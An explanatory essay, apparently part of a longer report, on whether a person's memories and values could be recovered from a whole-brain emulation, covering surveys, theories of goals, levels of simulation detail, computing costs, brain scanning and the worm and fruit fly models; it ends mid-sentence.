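*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, 33 of whom had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 of whom had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular details. They were more divided on whether a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules, would in principle reveal at least one specific memory, such as a password, with 45.6% agreeing and 32.1% disagreeing.

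The survey also described an animal's brain that had gone through aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at very low temperature. This stops all activity but should keep the cells, their connections and most of their molecules in place. Respondents had to assume the procedure had worked perfectly.

| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Could someone in theory decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain? | 41% |
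| Could someone in theory build an emulation that reproduces the animal's memory-related behaviour, using activity recordings only from other members of its species? | 40% |
| Could they do so with recordings from the animal itself? | 62% |

The difference between the last two figures suggests that many neuroscientists don't expect general knowledge of a species to substitute for measurements of the individual. But the 62% may be higher partly because that question also asked respondents to assume that the map of the brain was detailed enough to capture whatever stores memories.

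Answers to the first question clustered around 10% and 75%, and few respondents chose a number near the median of 41%. Memory specialists gave a lower median than the others, 30% against 50%, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance. Only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the others replied, and some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation" in their comments. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues present the results as a record of opinion, which doesn't settle how memory works.

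They also didn't ask about different types of long-term memory separately, though someone might reasonably be optimistic about recovering a password but pessimistic about recovering how Joan weighs an old promise against a new need.

### Where goals come from

Remembering the promise doesn't by itself make Joan want to keep it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its implications for AI safety, has an influential theory of where such wants come from. He divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the striatum (a deep brain structure that helps select actions), and it acquires nearly all its content during life. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits are largely fixed by genes, and it supplies drives such as hunger, pain avoidance and the desire for other people's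 approval.

A simple learning rule shows how the two might combine to produce a goal. Let V be the learning system's estimate of how good something is, and let r be the reward that the steering system delivers. Each experience moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward:

new V = V + α(r − V)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the estimate changes. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error, and neuroscientists have recorded dopamine neurons in animals that signal something very similar. Suppose α is 0.1 and each fishing trip with her father gives Joan a reward of 1. Her estimate of the river's worth starts at 0, rises to 0.1 after one trip and 0.19 after two, and reaches about 0.88 after twenty. If her twin sister, who has the same drives and learning rule, went only twice, the sister's estimate stopped at 0.19 and she cares about the river much less than Joan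 does.

Real brains have to value plans and ideas as well as places, so this rule explains at most a small part of how they assign value. Researchers have measured the dopamine signals, but Byrnes's division of the whole brain into two systems and the claim that all of Joan's goals grew out of inborn drives in this way are both hypotheses.

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, puts more weight on culture. He argues that the cortex learns concepts such as fairness and loyalty mainly by predicting what people will say and do, much as a language model learns them from text. Parents and friends then attach praise and blame to these concepts until the brain's reward circuits treat them as good or bad in themselves. Millidge thinks most people in rich countries have enough food and warmth that their inborn drives rarely guide their actions, so they rely instead on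 their idea of what they should do, which they have mostly absorbed from the people around them. He expects parts of this account to be wrong.

On this view, Joan's loyalty would be stored in at least three forms. Her concept of a promise is defined by its associations with other concepts, such as honesty and betrayal. A learned valuation makes keeping promises feel good. And her prefrontal cortex has acquired habits of thought that bring the promise to mind when she is deciding how to spend her money. Millidge points out that such habits can persist after a person has abandoned the values they came from. Somebody who stopped believing in a religion years ago may still feel guilty about a lazy Sunday. A simulation that preserved the habits but not the concepts might behave like Joan for some time without sharing her values.

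Byrnes accepts much of this but objects to the idea that inborn drives matter much less once people are fed and warm. He argues that such people still care about status, and that the desire to impress one's friends is as basic as the desire to eat. He also doubts that words are special, because we can value one meaning of a word and not another, and some people find it hard to put their values into words. Millidge replies that by "linguistic" he means abstract concepts generally, whether or not anyone has a word for them. He agrees that the drive for status is inborn, but says that what wins status depends on the culture, so the same drive can produce very different values.

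That leaves a narrower disagreement about how strongly the drives keep shaping an adult's values. Byrnes gives his own integrity as an example. He thinks social drives and particular experiences led him to value it, but he now feels some pull to act with integrity even when he is sure nobody would find out. Joan's promise may likewise have begun with a child's desire to please her father, and it has lasted even though she can no longer please him.

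Fred hates Steve and hopes one day to be free of the hatred. Byrnes suggests that ordinary desires come from hundreds of sources, while desires about our own desires come disproportionately from the drive for status. If so, Fred's hope may come in large part from wanting to be the sort of man people admire. It isn't obvious that this makes the hope any less his own, and no brain scan could determine whether it does.

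The dispute affects which errors in a brain simulation would do the most harm. If Millidge is right, a generic steering system might be good enough, because nearly everything distinctive about Joan's values would be in her cortex. If Byrnes is right, a simulated Joan whose drive for approval was slightly too strong might start out with the right values and lose them as she learned from new experiences. Nobody yet has a simulated brain in which to test either prediction.

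### Signals of worth

Neuroscientists can measure some of what happens in the brain when an animal or a person compares options. They have recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Suppose a monkey likes three drops of apple juice about as much as one drop of grape. Some neurons then fire at about the same rate for either offer, and faster for a better one. These neurons seem to represent how much the monkey wants an offer, on a single scale for both juices.

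Researchers studying people mostly rely on scanners that track blood flow, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tends to rise with how much a hungry person would pay for a snack. Researchers can use such signals to predict which of two snacks someone will choose, with accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing but far from perfect. Predictions are most accurate when the person strongly prefers one snack, but in those cases it would be easier to ask the person.

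A better scanner might well find a signal in the same place that rose when Joan thought about the river, and damage to this region has changed what some patients care about. But the signal fades when she turns to something else, whereas her commitment to the river lasts through the night. A simulation would therefore have to copy the stored connections that produce the signal, and they may lie all over the brain.

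A single number also leaves out why a person values something. Joan and a keen birdwatcher might have equally strong signals for the river, but the birdwatcher would accept a better river in its place and Joan wouldn't. Researchers could also record their responses to that offer, but they would then need to do the same for every other situation that might matter, including those nobody has thought of yet.

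The promise also influences which options Joan compares. When her roof leaks, she may never consider paying for the repair with the river money, so a recording of her brain would contain no signal of her weighing the two. Most people treat some commitments this way. Parents, for example, don't regularly reconsider whether their children matter more than a new car. Even a complete record of the choices such a person weighed would miss some of their most firmly held values.

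## Choosing the level of detail

A model that divided Joan's brain into a few dozen regions would be too coarse to represent her promise, and nobody could run a model of every atom. Anyone who wants to simulate her has to choose a level between the two. The choice determines what a scanner must record and how much computing the simulation needs, which can grow a thousandfold or more with each finer level.

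### When to stop adding detail

For recovering values, the best level is the coarsest one whose missing detail would not change the values recovered. Number the levels from coarse to fine, and let V(k) stand for the values that some method recovers from a model at level k. The modeler is looking for the smallest k such that

distance between V(k) and V(j) ≤ ε, for every finer level j

The tolerance ε should be greater than zero, because Joan herself might describe her duty to the river a little differently on Tuesday than on Wednesday. A model needn't match her answers more closely than she would match them herself.

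The right level of detail also depends on the method for extracting the values from the model. Simulating Joan thinking for a year may require a finer model than using a program to read her stored connections, because small errors in how her synapses change will build up over the year.

Researchers usually apply other standards. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. His central estimate was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition. A machine that met this standard could do Joan's job without caring about any river.

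Neuroscientists more often compare neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a benchmark called ZAPBench, in which a model receives ten seconds of activity from a larval zebrafish's brain and predicts the next thirty. Its score is based on the average error across more than 70,000 neurons. This score can be too lenient for judging values. If 200 of those neurons held a memory, a model could get all of them wrong and the score would barely change, because they make up less than 0.3% of the total. The score can also be too strict, because it penalises a model for failing to predict random variation that has no effect on what the animal wants.

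Standards for whole emulations have similar gaps. Sandberg and Bostrom count a model as an individual emulation if its activity is more like the original brain's than any other brain's, and they expect it to retain most of the original's memories and skills. A simulated Joan who had forgotten only her father's request would pass. The web version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, defines a minimal emulation as one with nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring diagram, a variety of cell types and realistic timing. This definition doesn't mention learning, so a model that can't learn could qualify.

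### Eleven levels

John Fiala proposed a series of levels of detail at the 2007 Oxford workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it for their roadmap. From level 4 onwards, each level stores everything the previous one does and adds to it.

| Level | What the model stores |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and reasoning in the form a programmer would write |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them, identical for the whole species |
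| 3. Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of each synapse |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages, currents and modulation within parts of each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
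| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes are, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Levels 1 and 2 are too coarse for recovering values. At level 1, a programmer would have to write Joan's goals into the model before anyone could recover them from it. Level 2 uses one map for everybody, so Joan and her neighbour would get the same model. Level 3 could hold information specific to Joan, but only if it models neurons individually. Liu and colleagues revived a fear memory in mice by activating the tagged cells and not the cells around them. A model that stored one average for the whole patch of tissue would have no individual cells to activate.

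A more detailed model requires less understanding of the brain but more computing. It needs a huge number of simple facts, such as the type and position of each molecule, whereas a less detailed model needs a few very complicated facts. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain: 10¹⁸ operations a second at level 4, 10²² at level 5 and 10²⁵ at level 6, the most detailed of the three.

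According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the roadmap's estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, and from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits of storage. The larger storage figure is nearly 90,000 times the world's digital storage capacity in 2025, which they put at about 16 zettabytes.

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected an emulation to need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, though others thought it would take at least level 5. He thought that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute to the brain's computations would probably take level 6 or finer. These were informed guesses, which nobody in 2007 had the data to test.

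### When small things average out

A model that leaves out the smallest parts of a system can still be accurate if the system has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of what happens at much smaller scales. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that the brain has this property. A computer program depends on whether each bit is 0 or 1, and hardly ever on the exact current in a wire, so an emulator can ignore the electronics. In a turbulent fluid, which lacks scale separation, small swirls keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones too.

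Scales can separate when small-scale variation averages out. Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 channels, each open half the time and independent of the rest. On average 5,000 are open, and the number typically differs from this by √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50, or 1%. A model could store the average instead of the state of each channel. If the patch had only ten channels, the average would be 5 and the typical difference about 1.6, or 32%, so the average would be a poor estimate of how many were open at a given moment.

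Sandberg and Bostrom think the scales might separate at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the detailed chemistry, or between individual molecules and their concentrations. If they don't separate anywhere, emulation is infeasible. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out a related assumption, that a finite number of features can describe all human behaviour. He adds that nobody knows whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses would be enough.

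Averaging can also hide important differences between synapses. For example, John Lisman proposed a memory enzyme that works as a switch. If the switch is on at half of a neuron's synapses and off at the rest, an average over the whole cell describes none of them. A model could store the switch's state as one bit per synapse instead of simulating the enzyme molecule by molecule. For 170 trillion synapses, that takes only 21 terabytes. Finding out that the switch exists and what it does is harder than storing its state.

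Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, made a similar complaint in *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said the workshop's white paper dealt almost entirely with acquiring structural data and didn't address system identification, which means working out the rules of a system whose inner workings are unknown. He considered system identification fundamental to the question of which level of detail to use. A microscope may show that two synapses have different shapes, but a modeler still needs to know whether the difference changes the signal.

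Chaos is a further worry, since it can arise in a system of just three neurons. A tiny error might grow until the simulated Joan was thinking about something quite different from the real one. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting errors smaller than the brain's own noise, because the simulated Joan would then be doing something the real one might have done anyway.

This standard seems reasonable for values. Random events in Joan's synapses affect what she thinks about over breakfast, but they don't make her abandon the river. If one stray pulse could change her mind about the promise, she would have no settled view for a model to recover.

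### What a finer model costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate how much computing two reference models require. The simpler one treats each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse has a pool of resources that runs down with use and then recovers. The two correspond roughly to level 4 and a simplified level 5. Neither includes glia, neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond) or long-term changes in synapses, so neither could form a new memory.

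The 2026 memo calculates the resources the finer model would need to simulate a human brain. It takes its figures per neuron and per synapse from the *Data Repository* of Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026). The memo's author says that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain these calculations, so the results need checking.

The model updates everything every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. A synapse takes about 8 operations per update:

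| Part | Arithmetic | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| One synapse | 8 × 10,000 | 80,000 |
| All synapses | 80,000 × 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ |
| All neurons | 3.45 × 10⁶ × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total | | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Synapses account for 98% of the computation because there are about 2,000 of them for each neuron. The total roughly agrees with the figure of about 10¹⁹ that Zanichelli and colleagues give in the web version of their report. The computation per neuron also looks plausible, since it works out at 690 operations per compartment per millisecond and their report gives a range from a few hundred to well over a thousand for this type of neuron model.

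An H100, a processor that Nvidia designed for AI, can perform about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind a brain simulation needs. A simulation that requires 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would therefore need about 209,000 H100s. The H100's theoretical peak is about fifteen times higher, but that figure applies to multiplying large, dense matrices, and simulating neurons mostly involves scattered, irregular calculations. Zanichelli and colleagues use the higher figure when they compare a human emulation with xAI's Colossus cluster, so their comparison understates how many processors the emulation would need.

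### Why memory sets the limit

Even 209,000 processors would not be enough if the simulation had to update every synapse at every step, because the processors would spend most of their time fetching data. Each synapse takes 16 bytes, so reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. At roughly 3 × 10¹² bytes a second for each H100, that would take nine million processors. The memo assumes that arranging the data more efficiently would reduce this to between 400,000 and a million.

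Most synapses receive no pulse at most steps, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives, using a single calculation to find how far it has recovered since the last pulse. This takes about 100 operations per pulse, so at one pulse a second, a synapse needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

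The neurons still need updating at every step, so the total falls only 44-fold, to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷. The memo allows for overheads and assumes a reduction of between 10-fold and 50-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues say the reduction would be several orders of magnitude even for the finer model, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If neurons account for 2% of the computation and that part doesn't shrink, the total can't fall more than about 50-fold, even if the synapses require no computation at all.

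Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce the memory required, because the model has to store a synapse's state even when no pulse is arriving. At 16 bytes each, the synapses fill 2.7 petabytes, within the range of 1 to 3 petabytes in the web version of the report. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so this takes 34,000 processors. Allowing synapses to learn roughly doubles the memory, and storing numbers less precisely brings it down to about 3.5 petabytes, which takes about 40,000 processors. In the memo, deleting the weakest synapses then reduces the count to 20,000 or even 10,000.

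Deleting weak synapses is risky for value recovery. If Ryan and colleagues are right that connections can preserve a memory the brain can no longer retrieve, some of the deleted synapses could hold what remains of something Joan has half forgotten. According to the memo, nobody has validated this kind of pruning in a detailed brain simulation, so 40,000 processors is the safer estimate.

Even that may be too low, because the memo says elsewhere that the variables for learning may need full precision, which would raise the memory to about 4.5 petabytes and the number of processors to 56,000. The memo also says that 5,000 processors would be enough for the arithmetic alone, but this seems to count the saving from less precise numbers twice, and about 9,000 is more likely. This doesn't affect the result, because memory requires more processors than that anyway.

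Counting in H100s also overstates the problem. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could store 3.5 petabytes. The supercomputer El Capitan already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. But memory has grown much more slowly than processing power. El Capitan has 540 times the memory of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and about 42,000 times its speed.

The processors must also exchange pulses quickly enough to keep up with one another. In 2024, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at about 1/120 of real time, so a day of a person's thinking would take about four months to simulate.

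### Details that might matter

The finer reference model may still leave out things that affect values. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, can do some computing. Two inputs might make a neuron fire if they arrive on the same branch but not on different ones, whereas a point neuron responds the same way in both cases.

In *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) measured how complex these neurons are. They trained artificial networks of a fixed size to predict the pulses and voltage of each of 24 detailed neuron models from its inputs. The worse the prediction, the more complex they judged the neuron. Both the shape of the dendrites and the way synapses respond added to the complexity. This is evidence against using point neurons to copy individual cells,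 though a neuron can be hard to imitate without its complexity affecting what a person values. Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations.

Neuropeptides are more directly tied to what animals want. There are hundreds of these signalling molecules, and their effects can last because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them. Roundworms that lack particular neuropeptides behave abnormally in many ways. In fruit flies, neuropeptides regulate feeding, aggression and sleep, and in humans oxytocin influences the bond between mothers and newborns. A model without them might keep Joan's memory of her father but get the strength of her attachment to him wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody yet understands how much neuropeptides contribute compared with electrical signals.

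Proteins and gene expression matter most for the update rules. The memo cites common antidepressants, which alter how people process emotions; benzodiazepines, which impair memory formation; and lost sleep, which disrupts the protein synthesis that stabilises memories. All three act on molecules that a model at level 4 or 5 mostly leaves out. According to the memo, a simulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but with a different temperament.

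There is also good evidence that brains can work without much of their detail. Some patients can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue. Memories also survive deep cooling during surgery, which suggests that a copy needn't include the brain's voltages and currents at the moment of the scan. In fruit flies, models based on the wiring diagram have predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming, although these models leave out most of the brain's chemistry.

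These two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. A stroke destroys some neurons and leaves the rest working normally, whereas a drug slightly changes what happens at a vast number of synapses. Leaving a detail out of a model is usually more like taking a drug, because it slightly changes many parts of the simulated brain at once.

Suppose a neuron has 2,000 equally strong inputs and the model gets each one wrong by 10%. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 10%/√2,000, or 0.2%. If every input is 10% too strong, the total is also 10% too strong. Robustness to injury is therefore a reason to tolerate random errors, but not the same error everywhere.

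An error that occurs everywhere should be easier to correct, though. It may come from one wrong constant in a rule that all human brains share, and researchers could measure that constant in other people. Scattered errors in Joan's wiring are harder to repair from general knowledge, because her wiring differs from everyone else's. Some brain chemistry also varies between people, for example because they carry different variants of the COMT gene, but researchers could find many of those differences in Joan's genome.

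Choosing the finest feasible level of detail can be risky, because every added detail brings new quantities that somebody has to measure. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that detailed models often have too many free parameters. A model with a thousand badly measured proteins could be less like Joan than one that left them out.

Experiments on small animals could partly settle how much detail is needed. According to the *At a Glance* summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a project to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons would probably cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could show which structures are essential. For value recovery, researchers would need to test learned preferences as well as behaviours like swimming or grooming. They could train a fish to avoid a certain colour, build a detailed model of its brain, then remove one kind of detail at a time until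 the model no longer avoided the colour. This would show how much detail a simple learned aversion requires, though reproducing a person's commitment to a promise might require more.

### What each level keeps

No one has run that experiment, so the entries below are judgments based on the evidence so far. They assume the modeler has accurate data for everything the level stores. A real model could also mix levels, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, with more detail in some parts of the brain than in others. If synapses store most memories, level 4 is the first that can hold most of what is particular to Joan, but her drives and way of learning may depend on chemistry from levels 5 to 7.

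| Level | Shared design | Memories | Goals | Update rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As the programmer describes it | Only those the programmer already knows | Only those the programmer already knows | Whatever the programmer writes |
| 2 | Rough layout | None | None of the subject's own | None |
| 3 | Layout and average activity | Some, if neurons are separate | Some learned ones, if neurons are separate | Simple rules, if added |
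| 4 | Most circuits, little chemistry | Most, if synapses store them | Most learned ones; drives only roughly | Rules based on the timing of pulses, if added |
| 5 | Most circuits, some chemistry | Also those that depend on how readily a cell fires | Most learned ones; drives more accurately | Also rules based on calcium, if added |
| 6–7 | Nearly everything | Nearly all | Probably all | Probably most |
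| 8–9 | Nearly everything | Also any held in the states of protein complexes | Probably all | Probably all |
| 10–11 | Everything, if anyone could run it | All | All | All |

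## Scanning one brain and making the model run

Suppose Joan agrees to let engineers scan her brain when she dies, and they choose a model that represents every neuron and synapse. No scanner can record that much from a living person. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but it measures blood oxygen in cubes about a millimetre wide, each containing tens of thousands of neurons. Microscopes can pick out single neurons in a living animal, but only across a few millimetres of tissue, and not sharply enough to map their connections. The engineers would therefore have to work on dead tissue, roughly as follows:

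1. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
2. They cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), or cut it into blocks and swell the blocks in a gel.
3. If they want to see particular molecules, they add antibodies that attach to those molecules and glow.
4. Electron microscopes photograph the slices, or light microscopes photograph the swollen blocks.
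5. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes.
6. Modelers give every cell and synapse its working parameters, such as how readily the cell fires and how strong the synapse is.
7. They connect the model to a simulated body.

Nobody has yet taken a whole mammalian brain through the first five steps.

### Slicing, swelling and tracing

The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, so each point in the images should be 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, imaging a cubic millimetre of tissue takes 10¹⁵ points, and imaging a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres takes 1.2 × 10²¹. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would fill 2 to 2.8 million petabytes, compared with less than one petabyte for Joan's naive wiring list.

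Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the existing connectomes. Expansion microscopy is newer. Light microscopes can't resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, but if the tissue swells to twenty times its width, a detail 10 nanometres across becomes 200 nanometres across. The 2026 memo gives these rough figures for a human brain:

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
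|---|---|---|
| Resolution | About 10 nanometres | About 20 nanometres sideways, 50 in depth |
| Time with one microscope | 190,000 years | 900,000 years now, 16,000 with faster optics |
| Cost of the scan | About $100 billion | About $4 billion with faster optics |
| Proteins it can show | One or two per slice | Four to six per round of staining, up to 20 in all |

The lower figures for expansion microscopy depend on equipment that doesn't exist yet. The best current method photographs 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. Other microscopes work 56 times faster, but their resolution is too low to trace every neuron, so someone would have to combine that speed with the higher resolution. The expanded brain would also be awkward to handle. Schons calculates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that at 24 times its original width, it would occupy 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

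Tracing the neurons has usually cost more than photographing them. Tracing software makes split errors, where it breaks one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it joins two neurons.

Even a tiny error rate is a problem in a large brain. Suppose the software has a 0.001% chance of losing track of a nerve fibre between one 30-nanometre slice and the next. A fibre that runs straight through a millimetre of tissue crosses about 33,000 slices, so the software has a 72% chance of tracing it all the way through. For a fibre a centimetre long, the chance is less than 4%.

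People therefore have to check the results. Correcting one fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. According to Schons, PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that Google Research released in 2025, raised the amount of tissue a proofreader can check in an hour from about 800 cubic microns to 67,200. At that rate, a human brain would still take about 18 billion hours, or a year's work for nine million people, so a human scan is out of reach until software does almost all the proofreading.

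E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to avoid most of the tracing. It gives each neuron a random combination drawn from 20 proteins. Antibodies reveal the combination along the whole length of the cell, where it serves as a barcode. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. That's enough to tell neighbouring neurons apart, though in a brain of 86 billion neurons each combination would occur about 80,000 times. The neurons have to make these proteins while they are alive, so Joan would need to receive the genes for them before she died.

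### One chance per brain

Scanning uses up the brain. If the engineers learn ten years later that they should have stained for one more protein, they can't start over with Joan's intact brain. They might have kept some of her tissue, but staining it again would reveal only the molecules that survived the original preparation.

The loss is worst when the missing fact is specific to one person. If the protein is a memory switch of the kind Lisman proposed, the engineers can't learn from other people's brains which of Joan's synapses had it switched on. They could recover that information only if the switch left some other trace that they did record, such as a difference in the synapse's size.

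Electron microscopy is risky in this respect because different receptor proteins look the same in its images. Expansion microscopy can distinguish them, but somebody has to choose the proteins in advance, and nobody knows how many matter. Schons suggests 500 as a reasonable upper limit. The 2026 memo recommends first scanning at least one whole mouse brain, preferably several, to check that the method collects enough information to build a working model.

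### Why a wiring diagram doesn't run

A connectome can be written as a table in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they inhibit it. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists what the table leaves out, including how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes to arrive, and the electrical properties of each cell. The simplest way to fill the gap is to assume that

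strength of the connection from j to i = c × A_ij

where c is the same number for the whole brain.

Suppose a neuron receives 40 synapses from one cell and 20 from another. A model that sets influence by synapse count gives the first cell twice as much influence as the second. But if the second cell's synapses are each three times as strong as the first's, the second cell actually has 1.5 times as much influence as the first.

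A scan provides some clues to how strong a synapse is. Schons reports that in 2021 Holler and colleagues measured signals between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were stronger. But electron microscopy shows little about the ion channels that determine how readily a cell fires.

The other approach is to record neurons in a living brain and adjust the model until its activity matches. The best recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues found cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish's neurons at once, half of the worm's and 1% of the mouse's. In people, a Neuralink implant records roughly 300 to 1,200 neurons out of 86 billion. Even complete recordings might not be enough, because different sets of parameters can produce the same activity. Researchers can narrow these down by switching particular neurons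 on or off, as they do in animals, and watching what changes.

Most of the parameters for a human brain would therefore have to come from the scan. Schons proposes training software on animal data to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules. Researchers would record activity in two small cubes of each animal's brain for about ten hours, then scan the same tissue. One cube would come from the same place in every animal, to show how individuals differ, and the other from a different place each time, to cover the rest of the brain. He says the idea is unproven and might fail entirely.

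Some of this paired data already exists. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish (the data behind ZAPBench), then scanned the same fish with an electron microscope. Asimov Press reported in early 2026 that the team expected to finish the fish's connectome that year.

### Why learning is harder to copy

These methods might produce a model that reacts correctly from moment to moment. The equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds are decades old and well tested. The update rules, which describe how synapses change, are much less certain. A synapse may strengthen or weaken over minutes or hours, and neurons grow and lose synapses over days or weeks. The slower changes depend on more of the cell's chemistry.

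To measure an update rule directly, researchers would need to see all the relevant details of a synapse, let the animal learn something, and look at the same synapse again. But the microscopes that show enough detail require dead tissue, so researchers can look only once. They can examine a synapse repeatedly in a dish, but there it doesn't receive the signals it normally would in a brain.

Comparing different animals helps only partly. Suppose researchers scan 1,000 synapses in untrained mice and 1,000 in trained mice, and the average strength is the same. Training may have changed nothing, or it may have made half the synapses 20% stronger and the other half 20% weaker. Synapses vary so much before training that even the spread of strengths might look similar in both groups. The researchers can't recover the rule unless they know which synapses changed and what signals those synapses had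 received.

The 2026 memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating each one in a known way, and fixing it at a chosen moment to see how it changed. This would produce many examples of the form "a neuron of this type, in this state, received these signals and changed in this way". A million examples would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many examples are needed. An example made by simulating the molecules would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 in a dish, but it would show every step of the change instead of just the end.

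The cost would mostly be one-time, because rules measured in other people's cells could largely be reused for Joan. People's update rules probably differ much less than their wiring does.

Until somebody knows the rules for how synapses change, a human emulation would be a frozen model. A frozen Joan could hear a question about the dirtier river and start to answer it, but the conversation would leave no lasting trace in her synapses, so she would forget it once the activity died down. Henry Molaison had similar trouble remembering new events, but he could still learn new skills, which a frozen model couldn't.

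If the rules are nearly right, the model fails more slowly. If each simulated day weakened the connections behind Joan's promise by 0.1% more than a real day would, those connections would have 69% of their proper strength after a year.

### The worm

Researchers published a connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after about a decade of tracing by hand. It was a composite of several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals, of both sexes and at different ages, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of any of them.

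This is partly because even small animals can be hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings sideways by nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings of moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. Without better recordings, modelers can't tell which parameters are right.

The most advanced simulation, BAAIWorm, connects a model of the nervous system to a simulated body, which crawls towards simulated chemicals. Its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn to associate a smell with an experience, as real worms can. It also doesn't represent any individual worm.

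### The fruit fly

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the complete wiring of one adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading had taken 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring into a running model the same year. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of all the connections with a single constant, which they adjusted by trial and error.

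They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and let the signals spread. Asimov Press reports that the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced activity in a grooming circuit. Most of the simulated brain stayed silent during the feeding test, so the test gives little evidence of how the silent parts would behave.

This is impressive for such a crude model, but it may depend on peculiarities of the fly brain. As Mineault points out, fly brains are wired very similarly from one individual to the next, and wiring determines more of their function than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more. Feeding and grooming are innate, so a model built from almost any healthy fly's connectome would probably have passed these tests. The tests didn't check whether the model had kept anything that this particular fly had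 learned.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming itself and eating, next to a display of its brain activity. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company, where Shiu now works, had connected his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

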